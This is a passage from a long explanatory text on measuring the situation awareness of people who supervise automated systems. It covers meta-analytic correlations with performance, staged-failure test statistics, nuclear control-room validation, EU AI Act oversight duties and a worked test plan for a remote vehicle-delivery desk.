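A predictiveness score can thus be nearly perfect even when the correlation is modest, and a study with enough useless measures still has a fair chance of scoring a full point. Bakdash and colleagues add that Endsley's sensitivity rates relied on the same at-least-one rule. Her rates of 94% for SAGAT, when researchers used it as intended, and 64% for SPAM may therefore overstate the sensitivity of both methods.

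Endsley also averaged the sizes of the correlations, but only those that were significant or marginally significant. Her averages were 0.53 for questions asked at the end of a trial, 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM. Bakdash and colleagues went back to 38 of the papers and found 241 reported correlations, of which her rule excluded 124. The overall average was 0.46 under her rule and 0.29 with all the correlations included. They estimate that 92% of the effects lie below 0.46.

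Including only significant correlations sets a minimum for the average. In a study of 24 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.27 to be even marginally significant. Endsley's rule would therefore discard a correlation of 0.26 from a study of that size, although 0.26 is the average in the larger meta-analysis.

She made this selection because, she reasonably argued, not all awareness is relevant to every kind of performance. Knowing vehicle 3's speed should help an operator stop it in time but has no obvious bearing on the neatness of the shift log, and averaging the two correlations would understate the first. But statistical significance is a poor test of relevance, because some irrelevant pairs of measures reach it by chance and some relevant pairs miss it in a small sample. Experts who had not seen the results could instead decide which pairs ought to be related. Unless the pairs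 are sorted this way, 0.26 describes the typical pair of measures in the literature and may understate the correlation for the best-matched pairs.

The analyses also treat repeated observations differently. Ten of the 38 papers took several measurements from each person and analysed them as if each came from a different person. One paper had ten participants but analysed a correlation of 0.32 as though it had 54, which made the correlation look significant (p < 0.02). With ten independent observations, a correlation of that size would have a p value of about 0.37. The main meta-analysis by Bakdash and colleagues uses a multilevel model to account for correlations that come from the same study.

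Missing results are another source of disagreement. Bakdash and colleagues counted 139 correlations that researchers in 14 papers had evidently tested but either left out or mentioned only as non-significant. The main meta-analysis fills these gaps with estimated values, which lowers the average. It cannot do the same for unpublished studies, so even 0.26 may be somewhat too high.

### Whether the true link is stronger

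Random error in either score weakens the correlation between them. Spearman's classic correction estimates what the correlation would be if both scores were free of such error:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of awareness score × reliability of performance score)

With illustrative reliabilities of 0.6 for awareness and 0.7 for performance, this gives

0.26 / √(0.6 × 0.7) = 0.26 / 0.65 = 0.40

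Awareness would then account for 16% of the variation in performance instead of 7%.

The correction for measurement error is only as accurate as the reliability estimates it uses, and researchers seldom report reliabilities. If the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.9, the corrected correlation is 0.31. It rises to 0.51 if reliability is 0.7 for performance and 0.373 for awareness, the lowest Cronbach's alpha from the nursing version of SAGAT. But alpha tends to understate SAGAT's reliability, so 0.51 is probably too high.

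The formula also assumes that the relationship is linear and that the errors in the two scores are uncorrelated with each other and with the true scores. An easy run violates the assumption that the errors are uncorrelated with each other, because the operator answers more probes correctly and also makes fewer mistakes when little is going on. This shared error raises the observed correlation, and dividing by the reliabilities inflates it further.

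A correlation corrected for measurement error is relevant to theory because it estimates how closely actual awareness and performance are related. It doesn't improve forecasts, because a tester has only the imperfect scores, which predict performance as poorly as the uncorrected correlation implies.

A study can underestimate how well awareness predicts performance if its participants have similar levels of awareness. Suppose that awareness and performance correlate at 0.50 across everybody who might do the job, but a company has hired and trained a group whose awareness scores have half the standard deviation. The expected correlation in that group is about 0.28. Many experiments instead mix novices and experts, which widens the range of scores and can make the correlation larger than it would be among working operators.

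The relationship between awareness and performance may not be linear. *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat* (Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of 39 F/A-18 pilots in which each improvement in a team's awareness added less to performance than the one before. If most operators already know enough to do the job, their scores lie on the flat part of such a curve and barely correlate with performance, even though losing track of the situation could still be disastrous for any one of them. A linear correlation would miss this pattern, but testers can check for it by plotting awareness scores against performance.

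### When the vehicle copes without the operator

In Endsley's theory, awareness makes success more likely but does not guarantee it, and an unaware operator can still succeed by luck. When the task is automated, an unaware operator will usually succeed, because the system does the job correctly most of the time whether or not anyone is following it.

In a hypothetical year of roadworks, the vehicles handle 95% of the sites by themselves. At the other 5%, operators who are aware of the situation stop the vehicle 80% of the time, and those who are not aware stop it 20% of the time. Half of the operators are aware at any given site.

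| | Crashes, aware operators | Crashes, unaware operators | Correlation of awareness with a safe outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| All roadworks | 1% | 4% | 0.10 |
| Only those where the vehicle fails | 20% | 80% | 0.60 |

In both rows, awareness prevents three-quarters of the crashes. The correlation is tiny in the upper row because nearly everyone there has a safe outcome. A weak correlation between supervisors' awareness and overall results is therefore poor evidence that awareness doesn't matter. Testing whether it matters requires looking at what happens when the automation fails, because that is when the supervisor is needed.

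This explanation accounts for at most part of the low average. It applies where automation does most of the work, but in the tasks that metadat gives as examples, simulated driving and air traffic control, participants usually do much of the work themselves. If the explanation is right, correlations should be larger in trials where the automation failed than in trials where it worked. Researchers could check this with existing data.

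### One ability, several processes, or a property of the system

Some critics think awareness scores correlate weakly with performance because situation awareness isn't one thing. Nadine Sarter and David Woods called it critical but ill-defined in 1991, and later argued that the term is a label for a variety of mental processes. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel objected in 2004 that saying somebody "lost situation awareness" replaces one unexplained term with another.

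On this view, the operator at the delivery desk needs to notice the cones, remember vehicle 1's request while she looks elsewhere, and infer from the old lane markings what vehicle 3 will do. People may be good at one of these and bad at another, and different jobs depend on them to different degrees. A single score would then predict performance well in some tasks and badly in others, which matches the results Bakdash and colleagues collected. Testers would do better to measure the process that a job depends on.

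In 2008, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended situation awareness as a concept distinct from attention, memory and workload, and from the decisions and performance that follow. They also held that theories in this field should successfully predict performance, and by that standard the average of 0.26 is weak support for their position. The most direct test is to measure attention, memory and workload as well, and see whether the awareness score still improves the prediction. The air-traffic experiment that compared SPAM, SAGAT-style questions and SART did this for workload alone. SPAM times improved the prediction for a few outcomes, but only 21 people took part.

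Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, found a brain signal that predicted task performance but did not correlate with awareness. This would be expected if performance depends on processes that awareness scores do not capture. However, the researchers had usable recordings from only 24 people for one technique and 29 for the other, and with samples that small, they would fail to detect a true correlation of 0.3 more than half the time.

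In Paul Salmon and Neville Stanton's account of distributed situation awareness, the relevant knowledge is spread across people and machines. The whole system is aware if each part gets the information it needs when it needs it, even if the parts don't share one picture. At 4 seconds into the roadworks scenario, vehicle 3's camera has the cones in view, the map displays the path into the closed lane, and the operator knows how to send a stop command, so the system contains everything required to prevent the crash. A tester who takes this view would trace where each piece of information was and why it did not reach the operator, instead of asking what she didn't know.

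If awareness is distributed across a team, a weak correlation between individual scores and performance is unsurprising. An operator can miss the cones without harm if a colleague mentions them in time, or see them and be unable to help because someone else has the controls. But when the operator's task is to correct the software, somebody has to understand that it is wrong, so testers still need individual probes. The distributed account is also harder to test, since a researcher can nearly always find some missing connection after a failure. To be as useful as individual scores, a map of the connections would have to predict which teams will fail.

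Because of these disagreements, the average of 0.26 combines measures of several overlapping things, and a better-defined one among them might predict performance better. Salmon and colleagues point out that no model of situation awareness is universally accepted, although Endsley's comes close, and that most instruments are each based on a particular model. SAGAT is based on the three levels, for instance, while SART includes the demands on a person's attention. *Situation awareness in virtual and hybrid care*, a review of 31 articles on remote medical care, found that most of them relied on an intuitive understanding of the term without defining it.

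### The charge of circularity

John Flach warned in 1995 that the concept of situation awareness invites circular explanations. For example, an investigator might say that the operator failed to stop vehicle 3 because she had lost situation awareness, when his only evidence that she had lost it is her failure to stop the vehicle.

Blaming a failure on poor situation awareness is circular when the failure is the only evidence of what the person knew. Accident reports are especially prone to this problem because nobody was questioning the crew at the time. An investigator can avoid it by using evidence from before the crash, such as a radio call in which the operator told a dispatcher that the lane was open.

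Freeze probes avoid circularity because the tester can score them without knowing how the run ended. An operator can answer every question correctly and still crash. The low average correlation between awareness scores and performance is also evidence that most measures are not circular, since a score that merely restated performance would correlate with it almost perfectly.

Some measures of awareness overlap with performance. Bakdash and colleagues note that researchers occasionally define awareness as performance on the task. The staged events that Pritchett and colleagues call testable responses have a similar limitation. If a tester infers that an operator was aware of the roadworks because she stopped the vehicle, that stop cannot also be evidence that awareness helps operators stop. Self-ratings made after a crash are partly circular too, because the crash influences the rating.

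A broader criticism is that no result could refute the theory. Its supporters can take a strong correlation as evidence that awareness matters and blame a weak one on unreliable scores, a narrow range of operators or helpful automation. Each of these explanations is sometimes correct, but it is convincing only if the researchers state beforehand what they expect to find. For example, they could say that knowing vehicle 3's path will predict stops when the vehicle fails but not when it works properly, and how large they expect the difference to be. A correlation near zero in the failures would then count against the theory.

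### Whether raising awareness improves performance

Even a strong correlation would not establish that awareness causes good performance. In *Accuracy and similarity of team situation awareness*, Mansikka, Harris and Virtanen found that fighter pilots' awareness was more accurate, and more similar across the team, in successful engagements. They conclude that poor awareness harms performance. But awareness was also better when a team was attacking than when it was under attack. A team that already has the advantage may find the situation easier to follow, so part of the correlation could come from success improving awareness.

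Designers and trainers need the causal effect, because they hope to improve performance by improving awareness. Walshe, Crowley and colleagues (2019), in *Educational Interventions to Enhance Situation Awareness*, combined studies of health professionals and found that simulation training raised measured awareness, with a pooled effect of 0.61 standard deviations. If the correlation of 0.26 were entirely causal and the training worked only through awareness, performance would improve by

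0.61 × 0.26 = 0.16 standard deviations

This would move an average person from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. The real effect could be larger, because a simulator also teaches practical skills, or smaller, if the correlation is partly due to able people doing well on both measures. Bakdash and colleagues warn that interventions that improve awareness may not meaningfully improve performance.

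An experiment can address the question more directly by changing what people know and measuring what they then do. At the delivery desk, the tester could teach a randomly chosen half of the operators before the shift that the vehicles follow painted lines. Some runs would contain a freeze probe at the roadworks, and separate runs would test whether operators stop the vehicle in time. Suppose the lesson raises correct answers about vehicle 3's path from 40% to 80% but successful stops only from 50% to 52%. Lack of knowledge probably did not hold most operators back, so the company should examine the console or the operators' reluctance to overrule the software. If stops rose to 75% instead, the company would have good evidence that the knowledge mattered, which a correlation between existing scores could not provide.

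## Using the measures to judge people and approve systems

A delivery company could use test results to choose between two maps, to decide whether a particular operator may supervise vehicles alone, or to argue that its service is safe because a person is watching. Each decision needs different evidence. To choose a map, the company must know which one helps operators more on average. To qualify an operator, it must know how well that operator performs. To show that the service is safe, it must know how often whoever is on duty would miss a failure, including kinds of failure that most operators will never encounter.

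The existing research is most useful for choosing a map, because most of it compares groups or designs. SAGAT's good record comes from studies that used it to detect differences between conditions, and Schömig and colleagues built PADA-AD to compare warnings and displays.

### Why a measure that works for groups can fail for individuals

Suppose a new map raises operators' true rate of correct answers to freeze probes by 5 percentage points. Each operator answers 30 queries, so luck alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 8 points. True rates also vary between operators, with a standard deviation of 5 points. With 50 operators on each map, the expected difference between the two averages is about 2.6 times its standard error, so the company has a fair chance of detecting it.

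If two operators use the same map and their true rates also differ by 5 points, the better one will get the higher score only about 61% of the time. Luck largely cancels out across 50 people, but one person's 30 answers are too few for that to happen.

A measure can even become better at comparing maps as it becomes worse at ranking people. If the operators' true rates had a standard deviation of only 1 point, the difference between the maps would be clearer, at 3.0 standard errors. But true differences between operators would then account for only about 1% of the variation in scores, so a ranking would be almost entirely due to chance.

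Selecting staff by their awareness scores is also a problem because the scores predict performance only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.26. Suppose awareness and performance scores both follow bell curves, and a company dismisses the tenth of its operators with the lowest awareness scores. Only about 20% of those dismissed would be among the worst-performing tenth, compared with 10% if the company had chosen at random.

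### How many failures it takes to judge one operator

Staged failures avoid this weak link, but a company needs a great many of them to show that somebody is highly reliable. Suppose an operator catches all of 20 staged failures. The 95% upper bound on her miss rate p is the value at which a perfect result would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.14

She could therefore still miss up to about 14% of such failures. The table shows how many failures a tester must stage to rule out a given miss rate, depending on how many the operator misses.

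| Misses in the test | To rule out a miss rate above 10% | Above 5% | Above 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| One | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| Two | 61 | 124 | 628 |

Staging 299 failures would take about 60 weeks at one per shift and five shifts a week. Most good operators would also fail such a test, because somebody with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of catching all 299. These figures depend on each failure being an independent trial, but an operator expects trouble after the first few.

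A short test is much better at revealing a serious weakness than at ruling one out. If an operator misses four of ten failures that her colleagues nearly always catch, bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Someone with a true miss rate of 5% would miss four or more in only about one of every 1,000 such tests. A company can therefore use ten staged failures to find people who need help, but not to certify that the others are safe.

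### Pooling operators to judge the system

The company can reach 300 failures sooner by staging ten for each of 30 operators. If nobody misses any and the trials are independent, the average miss rate for operators like these is probably below 1%. But each operator has faced only ten failures, so any one operator's miss rate could still be as high as 26%.

Pooling can also hide a weak operator. Suppose 29 of the 30 operators never miss a failure and the other misses 20%. The average miss rate is then 0.7%, and there is an 11% chance that the weak operator catches all ten failures she faces, which would give the company a perfect record.

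Ten results from one person also provide less information than one result from each of ten people. With a correlation of 0.10 between results from the same operator, the 300 trials provide about as much information as 158 independent ones, which raises the upper bound from 1% to about 1.9%. Staging one failure for each of 299 operators would avoid this problem and make every failure a surprise, but few companies have that many operators.

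How low the miss rate has to be depends on how often the vehicles fail:

expected crashes = silent failures × miss rate

If the fleet has 100 silent failures a year and the company will accept one crash, the miss rate can be no higher than 1%. If engineers reduce the failures to ten a year, a miss rate of 10% is enough, and 29 catches without a miss could demonstrate that rate. Improving the vehicle is often the more practical way to make the safety case, even after accounting for people's tendency to miss more failures when failures are rare.

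### Advice for military testing

Green and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses wrote their 2023 guide for operational testing, the last check of a military system before its general use. They caution against relying on surveys, and they want any system meant to improve awareness to have a requirement stating which of the three levels should improve and how.

Probes would interrupt a realistic exercise, so Green and colleagues suggest asking them in a simulator or in a side exercise that lasts less than a day and involves only some of the participants. The side exercise would use simpler missions than real ones, so that the testers always know the ground truth and can check the answers against it. Giving up some realism for this is sensible when the main exercise continues alongside.

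They also propose a way to measure awareness without extra questions. Soldiers already have to report certain facts their commander needs, called essential elements of information. A tester could count how many of the known facts they report and how many requests they answer correctly, and time their reports. At the delivery desk, operators might have to report every set of roadworks and the lane it closes. If logs list 50 sets of roadworks in a month and operators report 40 of them, 36 correctly, coverage is 80% and the correct-report rate is 72%.

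Green and colleagues stress that nobody has validated this proposal. An operator may notice the roadworks but be too busy to report them. She may also learn to look only for what is on the list. The reports would still be useful for checking whether information reaches the people who need it, since the dispatcher can't use a fact that the operator doesn't report.

### A driving test for automated cars

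The eight driving assessors who thought aloud in a simulated Level 3 car work for the CBR, the Dutch driver-licensing authority. Bazilinskyy and colleagues used their commentary to propose four competences that an examiner could check:

- scanning the mirrors, blind spots and road ahead after a takeover request, before steering or braking
- looking for the reason for the request
- taking over without a request when the system's driving disrupts traffic
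- checking which mode the car is in and operating the controls reliably

These competences describe what experts do, and nobody has yet shown that drivers who have them crash less. A language model extracted the underlying themes from the transcripts. Other models produced broadly similar themes, which gives some confidence in the summary but doesn't show that the experts' habits are the right standard. One assessor attributed his own alertness to his profession.

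The drives also show that it would be hard to give every candidate the same exam. Two of the experimenters tended to let awkward situations develop, such as a widening gap to the car ahead, and their participants often took over unprompted. Another experimenter sent many gentle requests. A candidate's apparent initiative could therefore depend on the examiner. Some requests puzzled even the assessors, so candidates shouldn't lose marks for failing to find a reason that isn't visible.

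The assessors received 88 takeover requests, roughly one every 7 minutes. A Dutch driving exam lasts about 30 minutes, which leaves time for perhaps four requests. A candidate who handles all four well could still have a failure rate as high as 53%. The exam can therefore check that she knows the routine, but it includes too few requests to show that she'll carry it out reliably.

It also cannot test whether she stays attentive after an hour of monotony. Bazilinskyy and colleagues suggest addressing sustained attention mainly in driver training. They also want learners to demonstrate ordinary driving skills before they are allowed to disengage, much as pilots learn to fly by hand before they train on advanced autopilots.

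### Validating a nuclear control room

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors in the United States, has a far more detailed procedure for judging a whole system. Its *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*, last revised in 2012, describes how staff review an applicant's evidence. The NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*, revised in January 2026, still refer reviewers to the 2012 document for detailed procedures.

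The central test is integrated system validation. O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues (1997) set out methods and criteria for it in *Integrated System Validation*. Crews work through normal operations, equipment failures and accidents in a realistic simulator of the finished control room. Some scenarios must have people monitor an important automatic system, and some must include a quiet period that ends in a sudden rush of signals.

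The applicant must measure plant performance, task performance, situation awareness and workload, and label each measure as pass/fail or diagnostic. For example, whether the crew starts emergency cooling in time could be a pass/fail measure, while answers to awareness probes could help explain why a crew was late. The applicant must resolve any problem that a pass/fail measure reveals before the design can be accepted. Diagnosis is a good use for awareness scores, because they can guide fixes without determining whether the design passes.

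Many of the NRC's other rules deal with ways to get a misleadingly good result:

- The validation team must not have worked on the design.
- Crews must represent the real workforce, and the applicant may not pick those known to perform well.
- Crews train until their performance is stable, but not on the test scenarios.
- Each crew gets a similar range of scenarios, in varied order. The NRC advises against assigning scenarios at random, because chance evens out differences only when there are many crews.
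- A pilot study comes first, with people who take no part in the real test.

When related measures disagree, the applicant has to find out why. Disagreements will be common if one of the measures is a self-rating, because self-ratings rarely match probe results. The applicant must also allow a margin because performance varies more in real operation than in tests, and must record the test's limits, such as the absence of pressure to keep producing electricity.

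The validation criteria set no minimum number of crews or required success rate, but applicants must document a statistical and logical basis for concluding that performance will be acceptable. If six crews each succeeded in ten scenarios, a failure rate of up to 4.9% would still be possible, even if all 60 successes were independent. Validation can find serious faults in a design, but the case for safety must also rest on engineering analysis and protections that work without the crew.

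Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), two human-factors psychologists at the NRC, explain in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* that the agency finalised a rule for advanced reactors, Part 53, this year. The rule distinguishes plants that need operators to help control an accident from plants that don't. Reviewers can then adjust the depth of their review to how much safety depends on people and how novel the design is. A designer whose plant doesn't need operators to intervene quickly has less to prove about their ability to do so.

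### What the EU AI Act asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, according to *Article 14*, artificialintelligenceact.eu's online copy of the law. *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that the article lists five things overseers must be able to do, and that Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to give them the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

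The second column below suggests how a tester could check each capability. The law itself doesn't prescribe these tests.

| What the overseer must be able to do | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and detect anomalies | Predictions of the system's behaviour; silent failures |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Wrong outputs mixed with correct ones, scored for hits and false alarms |
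| Interpret its output correctly | Probes about what the output means |
| Disregard or override it | Errors that the overseer can correct only by causing a delay or cost |
| Intervene or stop it safely | Timed stops that include every delay in the controls |

A quiz and a slide about overreliance would be weak evidence that a company had met the second requirement, because clinicians have followed wrong AI advice even after a warning that the system was unreliable. Testing what people do with wrong outputs comes closer to the law's purpose.

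These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026, amended the Act to postpone them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses in fields such as employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in certain regulated products. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for the listed fields and 2 August 2027 for the regulated products.

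Article 14 probably won't bind the delivery company directly. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes how the amendment moved machinery to the part of the Act's product list that leaves AI requirements mainly to each sector's own rules. That part already included motor vehicles.

Article 14 sets no sample size or pass mark. The *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, is about Article 14 and lists related standards, but it isn't clear that any standard yet specifies how to test whether an overseer can do these five things. For now, providers have to choose a test and justify it.

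### A test plan for the delivery desk

Suppose the company wants to introduce a new map and have each operator supervise four vehicles. It decides to approve the arrangement only if operators miss fewer than 10% of silent failures like the one at the roadworks. It should write down this limit, and how it will count late stops, before anyone sees the results.

The company can identify some problems without test participants. For example, the slow console's 3-second release takes up a quarter of the 12 seconds available. The company should fix this before the test, because otherwise the results will partly reflect a fault it already knows about.

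The company then compares the two maps by having 24 operators use both, half of them starting with the old one. Freeze probes come at random times, and the tester looks mainly at answers to the query about paths that a vehicle can't complete. If the new map doesn't improve those answers, the company has no reason to adopt it. The 24 operators will then know what the tester is interested in, so they can't take part in the main test.

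The main test needs 61 other operators, because 61 trials with at most two misses would rule out a miss rate above 10%. Each operator goes through the steps in this order:

| Step | Measure | Why it comes here | Result that would change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A long simulated shift with several harmless roadworks and one silent failure, recorded by an eye tracker | The failure can surprise her only once | More than two misses among the 61, or so many needless stops that the service couldn't run |
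| 2 | A self-rating, then a short interview | She still remembers the scene and hasn't seen the outcome | Most of those who missed it felt sure of themselves, so the company can't rely on operators to ask for help |
| 3 | Takeover requests and further silent failures | She already knows that vehicles can fail | Stops that come too late even when she expects trouble |
| 4 | Clips that stop before the vehicle chooses its path | They would have given away the cause | Most operators don't know that the vehicles follow painted lines |

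The run in step 1 ends when the operator stops vehicle 3 or at 12 seconds, whichever comes first. Nobody asks her anything before that, since even a question about her workload could make her look back at the map. Only this first failure counts towards the limit of two misses.

Suppose five of the 61 miss it. The observed miss rate is 8%, but the upper bound is about 16%, so the company can't approve the arrangement. It can use the other measures to decide what to change. If the five never looked at vehicle 3, four vehicles may be too many for one person, or the desk may need an alarm. If they watched it drive into the closed lane and then predicted in step 4 that vehicles steer round cones, the company should change the training. Either explanation would need further checking, because it would be based on only five people.

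After any change, the company needs to test 61 new operators. It must also report every attempt. If the true miss rate is 10% and the changes make no difference, the system has about a 5% chance of passing each test by luck, but a 23% chance of passing at least one of five.

A company with only 12 operators can't run this test, because even if all 12 caught their first failure, the miss rate could still be as high as 22%. The company could share a test with other companies that use the same desk, or fit its vehicles with a separate sensor that stops them in front of barriers, so that less depends on the operator.

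Approval after a simulator test should be provisional. On real streets, the company can compare operators' roadworks reports with its logs and examine every late stop. These records won't include unnoticed failures that did no damage, so a clean log doesn't prove that the simulator result holds.

### When scores have consequences

Once a test affects people's jobs, they have good reason to prepare for it. An operator who learns that the test involves roadworks can pass it by stopping every vehicle that approaches a cone. The harmless roadworks in the plan would expose this, provided that needless stops count against her. Operators can meet other targets more easily without becoming more aware. If the company scores them on how often they look at each camera picture, they'll look at every screen on schedule.

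Recordings made to measure operators can also be used for other purposes. A camera installed to explain missed failures could record who yawns, looks at a phone or leaves the desk, and a manager may want to use those records for discipline. Operators who expect punishment are less likely to report their own near misses, and those reports are among the few ways to learn about failures nobody planned. Signs of drowsiness can also reveal that an operator has a sleep disorder or takes medication. Green and colleagues point out that physiological recordings may be protected health information, which limits how testers can collect and store them. The company could reduce these risks by deleting the video once it has coded the run and by keeping individual results from managers.

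Some signals work worse for some people. Glasses can interfere with an eye tracker, and age and eye colour affect its readings. Suppose a monitor flags anyone whose eyes are off the screens for more than 10% of a shift, and it counts any time the tracker loses their eyes as time spent looking away. Two operators each look away for 5% of the shift. The tracker loses the first operator's eyes for another 2% of the shift and the second's for another 8%, because she wears glasses. The monitor flags only the second, at 13%, although both looked away for the same amount of time. Treating lost data as missing would fix this case. The company should also compare error rates across groups of operators before it uses the monitor on anyone.

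Timed answers have a similar weakness. An operator who is not working in her first language may take a second longer to answer a spoken probe and be scored as less aware than she is. Comparing her times with those on simple questions, such as the colour of a symbol, would correct for some of this delay.

An operator may also score low because hardly anybody could do the task. Suppose the company keeps the slow console and vehicle 3 sends a takeover request 6 seconds before the last moment to act. Releasing vehicle 1 takes 3 seconds, which leaves the operator 3 seconds to look up, understand the scene and decide. In Lu's experiments, people needed 7 to 12 seconds just to work out how many cars were around them. Most operators would probably fail, and dismissing them wouldn't solve the problem because their replacements would also have only 3 seconds.

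The company should therefore try a scenario on experienced operators before using it to judge anyone, under the same conditions, including the same number of vehicles and no warning of what will happen. If 27 of 30 succeed, a colleague who repeatedly fails may need training or a different job, but if only 12 succeed, the company has to change the desk, the workload or the vehicle.
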